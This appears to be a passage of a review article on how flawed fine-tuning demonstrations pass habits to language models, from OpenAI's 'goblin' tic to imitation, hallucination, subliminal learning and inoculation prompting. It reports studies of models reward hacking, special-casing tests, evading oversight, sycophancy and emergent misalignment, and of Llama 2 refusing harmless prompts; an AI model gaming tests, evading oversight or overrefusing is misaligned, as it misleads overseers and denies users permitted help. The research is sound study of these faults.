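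To test for this, OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, but the absolute changes may have been very different. If 1% of Nerdy answers mentioned goblins and the rate elsewhere was 78 times lower, tripling both would take them to 3% and about 0.04%. Anyone reading a few hundred ordinary answers would probably miss the second increase.

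OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the personality training. That caution seems about right, because something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly, but OpenAI does not report one.

### How rollouts became demonstrations

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
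2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in rollouts.
4. Developers use rollouts as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
5. The model trained on them produces the tic more readily.

In the fourth step, an answer shaped by the reward becomes an example for a new model to imitate. The new model learns to mention goblins along with the rest of the answer, even if no later reward favours them.

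In an invented example, 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, and the reward gives those answers an extra 0.3 points. With β at 0.2, the ideal policy mentions goblins in 4.3% of its answers. A new model trained only on that policy's answers starts at 4.3%, and another round with the same reward raises the share to 17%. Repeatedly selecting top-rated answers would have a similar effect. If the developer removes the reward before the second round, the share stays at 4.3% instead of returning to 1%.

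A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI gave no counts and did not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without these examples, so it is unclear how much of the model's habit came from imitating them.

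Other research casts some doubt on the last step. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or belief, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. Under SFT, the trait mostly faded or stayed level, and when it occasionally grew, the text usually became less coherent. The trait grew reliably only under DPO, when the same model was repeatedly trained to prefer its own outputs, and this effect disappeared when each cycle started afresh. These results fit the invented example, in which imitation passes the habit on and the reward makes it grow.

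### The order of the fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. Creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4's answers, as one would expect, since the Nerdy personality had produced two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them.

Those changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees testing the model in Codex noticed the habit immediately. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something more like a goblin.

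OpenAI's remedy in Codex was an instruction in the prompt, which Willison (2026) quotes: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". It makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the request. The instruction became public with Codex's open-source code, before OpenAI explained it. An Ars Technica report quoted on Slashdot noted that the instruction appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, and that the prompts for earlier models in the same file did not contain it.

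An instruction like this suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the creature words.

Christoph Riedl, a Northeastern University professor commenting as an outsider, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that companies are under pressure to release models and have limited capacity to test them. A related problem is that when training runs overlap, a fault can enter the next model while researchers are still investigating it in the current one, as the timing of GPT-5.5 illustrates.

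### What outsiders have tested

Before OpenAI's explanation appeared, a forum user spent about an hour looking for goblins in five GPT models and described the results in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. The user asked each model ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three newer models never did. The user took this as evidence against RLHF as the cause, but ten answers per model are too few to detect a rare habit. A word that appears in 1% of answers will be absent from all ten about 90% of the time.

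The same post quotes Arena, which had plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models in its own traffic, where the Codex ban did not apply. The post cites the plot as evidence that the habit was real, but the plot does not show what caused it.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a more controlled test on small open models. They generated answers to ordinary requests using the first line of the Nerdy prompt plus an instruction to always include "Goblin", and kept the answers that complied. They then fine-tuned models on these answers under different system prompts and measured how often the models mentioned goblins.

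| Prompt during fine-tuning on goblin answers | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only under a persona barely spread the habit. This could still fit OpenAI's account, because OpenAI measured relative growth, and 0.4% could be a large multiple of the rate in a model that hardly ever mentions goblins. The other rows support the concern about reused rollouts. When the goblin answers came without a system prompt, as general demonstrations might, the habit appeared under many kinds of prompts. The effects of later persona training then spread widely too.

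Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that also influences its behaviour in other roles. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four kinds of behaviour, habits tended to spread further when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was closer to its default representation. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on answers that all mentioned goblins, so it doesn't reproduce a reward that slowly makes a rare word more common.

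They also tested a way to confine a habit to the system prompt it was trained under, using a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers without a system prompt close to what they were before fine-tuning. When the team trained on goblin answers under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in another. Goblins under the training prompt became slightly more common. The penalty could help a developer train a personality without changing the default assistant, but it is less suited to demonstrations meant to change the default assistant's behaviour.

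*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the latest releases. A September note from OpenAI on the wording of GPT-6 Sol and Luna gives before-and-after examples but no overall rate of tics. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether filtering the data solved the problem.

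### Why overconfidence would be harder to trace

*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum essay published soon afterwards, points out that people noticed this fault because a text search could find it. It suggests that similar leaks from one training condition into another probably happen much more often than anyone notices. That is a guess, but every stage of OpenAI's investigation depended on having a word to look for. The company counted the word in ChatGPT's traffic, compared its frequency between personalities, sorted rollouts by it and searched the SFT data for it.

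Overconfidence has no such marker. "Definitely" is appropriate only if the answer is correct, so a checker needs to know which answers are correct. Even then, a single answer is little evidence. Suppose a model gives its confidence as 90% on each of 100 answers, and 85 are correct. A perfectly calibrated model would get 85 or fewer right about 7% of the time.

Users are also less likely to complain about errors in assertive answers. People noticed the goblins because they were out of place, whereas Hosking and colleagues' raters tended to miss such errors. User feedback could therefore reward assertive but wrong answers instead of exposing them.

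Confident language would also be harder to filter out. Wu and colleagues distinguish how often a pattern appears from how often it appears without good reason. In GPT-5.5's data, the two differed greatly for "frog", so deleting every example with the word would have removed mostly good answers. A filter for confident language would have the same problem on a much larger scale. Some faults can also survive even after a filter removes every example that visibly shows them.

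A version of OpenAI's audit could still work for questions with known answers. Researchers could take rollouts that give the same wrong answer and check whether the reward favours the confident ones over the hedged ones. They would first have to suspect overconfidence, just as the November check included "goblin" because one researcher had happened to notice it.

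## Experiments with flawed demonstrations

OpenAI could filter creature words out of its training data because a text search finds them. Other researchers have fine-tuned models on demonstrations with faults that are harder to see, and measured what the models learned. Some of these demonstrations show cheating. Others contain only correct answers, and the problem is what the writer knew or which instructions the writer had followed.

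### Style without knowledge

In 2023 many developers tried to catch up with ChatGPT by fine-tuning open models on its answers. The team behind one such model, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. It fine-tuned GPT-2 and two of Meta's LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of this mixture, and used the same models without the fine-tuning as controls. Then 71 crowd-workers compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal or better.

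On tests with known answers, however, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and adding data didn't help. These tests covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, programming problems and factual questions. The scores below are for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about people, places and things.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
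|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. This was close to the 83% rate at which ChatGPT used a list again when given the same prompt a second time. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had. Its answer was wrong throughout, whereas ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

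The demonstrations were generally good, but they were flawed in that they contained far more knowledge than the learner had. Fine-tuning could pass on the form of an answer much more easily than the knowledge behind it. The imitation models also usefully picked up ChatGPT's tendency to avoid toxic text.

The fall from 17 to 10 probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a chatty answer can lose the point even when it contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a conflict between conversational training data and the format of the tests. The gains in the last row probably also overstate the knowledge gained, since the 6,000 examples taught the model to reply in a few words. The researchers also removed programming prompts from the human evaluation because crowd-workers couldn't review them reliably. Still,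 none of the test results supported the raters' impression that the small models had nearly caught up.

The broader conclusion, that imitation is a poor way to gain ability, is now out of date. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had fine-tuned on answers from R1, a model that writes out long solutions step by step. They were much better at mathematics than the models DeepSeek had started from, and this kind of imitation is now a routine way to train small reasoning models. A likely reason is that a small model can often carry out the steps of a worked solution and learn to combine them, whereas it cannot work out a fact it has not learned, such as the name of a film's director. Stronger starting models and larger, better-checked sets of demonstrations probably helped too.

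### How correct answers can teach guessing

Gudibande and colleagues concluded from their results, counterintuitively, that a developer may want to avoid imitating better models, because demonstrations containing facts that the model being trained lacks teach it to guess. They credit this argument to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others.

In an invented example, a well-informed person answers 100 questions about where people were born and gets all of them right. The model that will imitate these answers knows 60 of the birthplaces. For each of the other 40, it can only narrow the answer down to five equally likely cities. The demonstrator never wrote "I don't know", so the model wastes any probability it gives to those words. Its best strategy is to give each of the five cities 20%. On similar new questions, it will then get 68 out of 100 right and state 32 false birthplaces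 in the same tone as the true ones.

If the demonstrator had instead written "I don't know" for exactly the 40 people the model knew nothing about, the model could have learned to admit ignorance. The opposite mismatch is also harmful, because a demonstrator who admits ignorance about things the model knows teaches it to withhold them. Whether a demonstration helps or harms a model therefore depends on what that model already knows.

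The argument depends on a model having some internal signal of whether it has learned a fact. Without one, no set of demonstrations could teach it when to answer "I don't know", and it could only be trained to always guess or never answer.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such demonstrations in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). They used short factual questions that the model had to answer from memory.

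To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question many times before fine-tuning, with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorted the questions into four groups:

- The model's most likely answer was right every time.
- Its most likely answer was right with some prompts and wrong with others.
- Its most likely answer was never right, but more random sampling sometimes produced the right one.
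- It never produced the right answer.

They called the facts in the last group "unknown". This is a practical definition, since a model might encode a fact that none of the attempts brought out. They then fine-tuned models on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the models on other questions. The set with no unknown facts was the control.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on held-out questions peaked, it could reproduce most of the known training answers but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did little harm. With further training the model learned them too, and its accuracy on other questions fell. The researchers summarised the pattern with a linear formula:

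accuracy = b₀ + b₁ · (known examples learned / all examples) + b₂ · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Each known example that the model learned was associated with slightly better answers elsewhere (the fitted b₁ was positive), and each unknown one with slightly worse answers (the fitted b₂ was negative).

The length of training therefore matters. InstructGPT's developers chose to train for 16 passes based on reward-model scores and human ratings, which may not reveal a rise in plausible falsehoods. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping early avoided most of the damage. Removing the unknown examples made long training safer, and so did replacing their answers with "I don't know", although that model then declined to answer some questions. The model did better after training on facts it recalled only some of the time than after training on only the best-known facts.

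These results all come from one model and one kind of task. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues) extended them with a purpose-built set of biographies, and tested reasoning about the facts as well as recall. Most earlier studies mixed several types of knowledge in training, which makes it hard to tell which type causes which errors.

Whether guessing is the right explanation is less clear. The argument about birthplaces predicts confident errors on things the model never knew. But Gekhman and colleagues also found errors on facts the model had known before fine-tuning, which the argument does not predict because the model's best guess on those facts is the right answer. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues attribute these errors to knowledge degradation, in which learning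 new facts damages the model's knowledge of old ones. Their remedy is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs.

Dang and colleagues cite evidence for both accounts. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions with responses like those paired with unfamiliar examples in training, which is consistent with a learned habit of guessing. Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to produce the words of the answer even in unrelated contexts, which looks more like interference. Both effects could operate at once. The "I don't know" result cannot distinguish between them, because relabelling removes both the example of guessing and the new fact.

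### From minor cheating to serious cheating

Some faults are visible in the text but seem too small to matter. For instance, a developer might leave in a few demonstrations that game a test if they wouldn't hurt anyone.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* fine-tuned models on demonstrations of reward hacking in tasks where the hack did only minor harm, then tested them on tasks where a successful hack would do serious harm. The rate of successful hacking on those tasks rose from 28% before fine-tuning to 78% afterwards. In another run, every training task lacked oversight, so the demonstrations never showed a model hiding anything. Even so, the rate of successful hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%.

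The tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, although their content varied. A model could therefore have learned only to pick the cheating option in scenarios of this form, not to cheat more generally. People who checked the scenarios judged that 88% of those with a possible hack worked reliably as intended, compared with 64% of those without one. The results depend mainly on the scenarios with a possible hack.

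Many standard models hacked surprisingly often without any fine-tuning, so the demonstrations strengthened an existing tendency. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised from demonstrations of hacking much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. A result from one family of models is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in another.

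### Hacking without a single hack in the data

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) describes a case in which deleting every demonstration that contained a hack did not prevent reward hacking.

They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with some test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the wrong one, and they counted any solution that did so as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

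1. The model answered under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected non-hacks and removed any hacks that remained. This left 146 demonstrations, each with some written reasoning followed by an honest solution.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these demonstrations with the system prompt removed.

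On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before training. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same answers with the system prompt left in, and its hacking rate fell. The increase therefore depended on removing the system prompt that had shaped the answers.

Azarbal and colleagues point to the reasoning in the demonstrations. In half of the 146 demonstrations the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model considered adding a condition to work around the error, then settled on the correct logic. The code did not game the test, but a model that imitates the whole demonstration also practises thinking about workarounds, now without being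 told to.

An invented example shows how this can raise the number of hacks even if training makes each line of thought safer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers whose reasoning dwells on the tests | 10% | 40% |
| Hacks among those answers | 60% | 45% |
| Hacks among all other answers | 5% | 3% |
| **Hacks overall** | 10.5% | 19.8% |

If 80% of a model's answers already dwell on the tests and that share stays the same, its overall hack rate falls from 49% to 37%, given the same hack rates in the other two rows. The team saw a similar pattern when it trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's filtered answers. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both started with high rates. In every model, though, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

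### Objections to the perfect-labels experiment

One reader of the post questioned whether the labels were perfect, since a language model judge had done most of the filtering. Azarbal and colleagues replied that with only 146 examples they could read many of them, and that they had found and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge because the model chose between a hack and an honest solution.

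Another reader suspected a selection effect. If filtering mostly removes problems that the model is likely to hack, then in the remaining data the model is talking about hacks on problems where it was never likely to commit one. Sampling ten answers per problem weakens this objection but doesn't eliminate it. If the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, all ten answers will be hacks about 35% of the time, and the problem will be dropped.

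The post also reports that training on honest answers without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on answers that were all hacks. A critic pointed out that this comparison is uneven. Ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model could learn to hack when told to and had less reason to hack otherwise.

Some readers were not very surprised by the result. Developers already use a similar method deliberately, generating answers under a carefully written prompt and training a model to give such answers without it. The new finding is that the prompt still affected the trained model even though every answer that did what it asked had been removed from the training data. A reader of the later copy of the post added that filtering itself creates a difference between training and testing, because the model sees no hacks in training but is free to write them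 in testing.

Turner took the result as support for his view that training reinforces the computation that led to an answer as well as the answer itself. In the discussion, a commenter distinguished two claims. Training on written reasoning makes a model write similar reasoning more often, almost by definition. But it may not strengthen the hidden computation that first produced the reasoning, since the model might find a different way to produce the same words. The experiment bears mainly on the first claim. Training on the code alone would show how much of the effect depends on the written reasoning. The authors agreed that this test would be valuable, but the post does not include it.

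They also say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Their result comes from one programming task and its multiple-choice variant. The result matters more for developers who reuse answers written under special instructions, as can happen when reinforcement-learning rollouts become demonstrations.

The same swap can also help developers. Azarbal, Gillioz and others have since proposed generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training on them as if the prompt had permitted it. According to *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, this kept models from learning to special-case incorrect tests, overwrite their evaluation code or become sycophantic, even though the training signal mistakenly rewarded such behaviour. In their summary of the method, they warn that the direction of the swap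 is crucial, because the opposite swap strongly induces misbehaviour.

### Traits in unrelated data

A careful reader could find hints in the reasoning of the 146 demonstrations. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, works without such hints. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every output that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

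A calculation suggests why it matters that teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose that the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave it the trait. On any set of prompts, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and δ is

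δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompts are about. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and nothing would guarantee this. The calculation is idealised, and it does not cover a teacher that owes its trait to a prompt.

The experimental evidence fits it reasonably well. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* used the same reasoning to argue that the effect it reported was not purely subliminal, since that effect carried over to other models. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that the evidence for subliminal transmission comes from pairs that share a model, and that results for other pairs are mixed.

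That paper also reports an experiment with ordinary language instead of numbers. A teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences, and strict filters kept only faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences had nothing to do with the trait, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. For eagles the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. A filter for statements about the trait would have found nothing in the first case and only statements against the trait in the second.

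Other teams reproduced the effect in 2026 but found that it varied. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds it in eight new kinds of training task, compared with control students whose teacher had a neutral prompt. Even within a task, some traits were passed on and others were not. In summarisation, a preference for whales was passed on at close to 100% and one for giraffes not at all. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) replicates the original animal result but finds that transmission varies between traits, tasks and models.

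*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* goes further and ties the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights have less to worry about. Most of these experiments concern a model's favourite animal, a harmless preference that is easy to measure. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* cites Cloud and colleagues for a case in which misaligned behaviour spread in a similar way.

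### Inoculation prompting

Removing bad examples can fail. Another option is to keep them and change the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add to each training prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. The demonstration then shows a model following instructions, so training on it is less likely to teach the model the behaviour in general.

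In a simplified calculation, when a demonstration shows a behaviour to which the model gives probability p, the training step raises the log-odds of that behaviour in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.95 when p is 5%, but only 0.10 if an added instruction has already raised p to 90%. The model then has little left to learn about the behaviour, but it can still learn everything else in the demonstration.

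The researchers tried this on four sets of flawed demonstrations. They also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the behaviour before training, and correlated this with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation.

| Fault in the demonstrations | What the added instruction did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Asked for such code | 0.57 |
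| Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always get high scores | Described that pattern | 0.90 |
| Praise for a user whose mathematics is always right | Told the model that the user was correct | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but toxic replies on Reddit | Asked for a mean reply | 0.69 |

In all four settings, suitable instructions reduced the fault without much loss of the skill that the data was meant to teach. In the programming setting, even when every demonstration was a hack, two of the four instructions produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the starting model did. It had presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow the request from the same examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from having different prompts in training and testing. Inoculation also worked better than the simpler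 method of training as usual and adding a warning against the behaviour at test time.

The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Telling the sycophantic model "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" worked much worse. The explanation is also incomplete. None of the instructions made the Qwen 2 base model hack before training, so by the calculation above they should have had no effect, but they helped. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't cover reinforcement learning.

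A more basic limit is that someone must know about a fault to describe it. OpenAI could not have inoculated a model against goblins before anyone had noticed them. Adding these instructions to clean data did not significantly harm the skills being taught, although one model became worse at following instructions. A developer could therefore inoculate against a fault that is only suspected.

Inoculated models can also retain the unwanted behaviour and show it under certain prompts. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when prompted to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines a harder case, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Tan and colleagues had reduced it by training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil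 assistant". In the 2026 paper, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned in the same way still gave misaligned answers under various other system prompts, including a benign one.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. In Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, the behaviour tended to return when a prompt put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The finding is a correlation and covers only two behaviours, but it suggests that a developer can't find the risky prompts just by looking for ones that resemble the inoculation instruction.

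## How developers check demonstrations before fine-tuning

Inoculation prompting works only against faults that a developer knows about or suspects. To find the others, developers have to examine the demonstrations and the people and models that produce them. Several teams have published how they do this, but they rarely measure whether a particular check caught the fault it was meant to catch.

### Testing the writers

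Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria to choose the contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers compared both with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a writing score of 6, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective.

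This screening selected people who notice offensive or harmful text. It did not test their knowledge of facts or programming, so it gave little protection against errors in fluent text. It also did not clearly make contractors more consistent. A second group from the same suppliers, hired without the screening, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

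Under their instructions, contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness for training data, but did the opposite for the final evaluations. A contractor who followed the training instructions could therefore reasonably write a useful-sounding answer where an evaluator would have wanted caution.

The team chose the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model by its reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than the fit to held-out demonstrations did. Choosing among a few saved versions this way also optimises for the reward-model score, though much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. If the reward model overrates hedging, a version that hedges more is more likely to be chosen.

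Meta tested its writers more thoroughly, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Candidates took four tests:

1. A timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, with a pass mark of 90% on the first part.
2. 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, with a pass mark of 80% agreement with Meta's criteria.
3. 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, where candidates had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26.
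4. Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts, with an average score above 4.

Content managers then reviewed the finished demonstrations. They approved an answer if it fitted the conversation, followed the prompt, contained no writing errors and avoided criminal, dangerous, abusive or sexually explicit content. They could correct small problems themselves, and returned answers that had large problems with feedback. None of the published criteria requires the answer to be true, so a well-written but false answer could meet all of them.

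Meta preferred these vetted demonstrations to millions of examples from other sources, many of which it found too uniform or too low in quality for training a conversational assistant. It reports that results "notably improved" when it switched to the smaller set, and it stopped collecting after 27,540 demonstrations. It doesn't say how large the improvement was, or how much came from better writing rather than a closer match to conversation. Data from different suppliers also produced markedly different models, so Meta still had to check the suppliers' work.

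Meta's staff also compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the SFT model and found that the model's were often as good. They concluded that annotators should spend more time comparing answers and less time writing them. This saves money, but it makes the assistant depend more on ratings, so rater errors affect it more.

Reviewing answers one at a time can also miss a problem with the set as a whole. One of Meta's sample demonstrations declines to insult a user who asked for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast. That answer is defensible, but a model trained on many refusals may refuse too much. Llama 2 declined to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, treating the name as a reference to a drug. As Meta increased the share of safety data, the refusal rate on harmless prompts containing alarming words rose from 15% to 27%.

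### A thousand curated answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. They hypothesised that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to answer in.

The set had 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 Reddit stories, 50 examples from a collection of language tasks and 200 answers that the researchers wrote themselves in a uniform tone. They took top Stack Exchange answers that scored at least 10 and were 1,200 to 4,096 characters long, and removed any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. They selected the Reddit stories by hand because votes there often go to jokes. Votes reflect what a site's users are looking for,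 so they worked better as a filter on Stack Exchange than on Reddit.

Crowd-workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. They therefore preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. These comparisons measure preference, not accuracy, and Gudibande and colleagues' raters had been impressed by imitation models that did no better on factual tests. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a few demonstrations can teach a pleasing format, but weaker evidence about accuracy.

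Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of filtering by training 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either filtered or unfiltered. ChatGPT graded the models' answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale, and those trained on filtered data scored about half a point higher. Part of that gain may reflect length, because the filter removed short answers and AI judges often favour long ones. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data did not improve scores further. Models trained on Stack Exchange's varied questions did better than those trained on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, although the two sites also differ in other ways.

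Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. So 30 bad examples could presumably do real damage in a set this small. LIMA had only 13 demonstrations of how to handle harmful requests, and it answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely. But when a user planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a medicine and claimed to have used it on dogs itself.

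### Llama 3 and machine-written demonstrations

By 2024, models were writing most of Meta's fine-tuning data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the latest version of the model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best one. By the best-of-n formula, choosing from 30 answers shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of up to 2.4 nats, and Meta repeated the process over several rounds. The demonstrations therefore already favoured what the reward model scored highly before Meta applied any other filter.

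In early rounds, Meta noticed too many emoji, exclamation marks and apologies in its data, so it wrote rules to remove or modify such examples. It balanced the share of examples containing phrases like "I'm sorry" instead of deleting them all, which makes sense because some answers should contain an apology.

Two models then scored the quality of the examples. The reward model rated an example as good if its score was in the top quarter. Llama 3 itself scored general answers for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and those with full marks were rated as good. The two models often disagreed. Meta kept an example if either rated it as good, because this combination found the most good examples in an internal test. However, it also lets through the mistakes of both models. If each wrongly approves 10% of bad answers, independently of the other, 19% of bad answers get through. Requiring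 both to approve would reduce this to 1%, but would also discard many good answers.

Programming data went through stricter checks. Software looked for syntax errors and other common faults, and Llama 3 wrote unit tests and ran each solution against them. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Only dialogues that passed every check entered the training set. However, the model could change its tests instead of its code, so a solution could pass because the code and tests shared the same mistake. Meta acknowledges that the procedure does not guarantee correctness.

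Meta used an earlier Llama 3 model to score some programming answers that mixed prose with code fragments nobody could run. Each answer could earn one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta initially kept only answers with both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. If 30% of prompts were hard, for example, and the filter passed 80% of answers to easy prompts but 20% of answers to hard ones, hard prompts would make up only about 10% of what remained. To fix this, Meta revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

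Meta also checked demonstrations against what the model had learned. It generated questions from passages of the pretraining text, sampled several answers from Llama 3 and had the model grade them against the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta wrote a refusal for the model to imitate. This addresses the problem that training on correct answers can teach a model to guess if it has not learned the facts in them.

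### Filters and measured gains in 2025 and 2026

Open projects now use far more demonstrations than people could read, so models do most of the checking. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 939,000 SFT examples for OLMo 2, compared with 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for the final stage of reinforcement learning.

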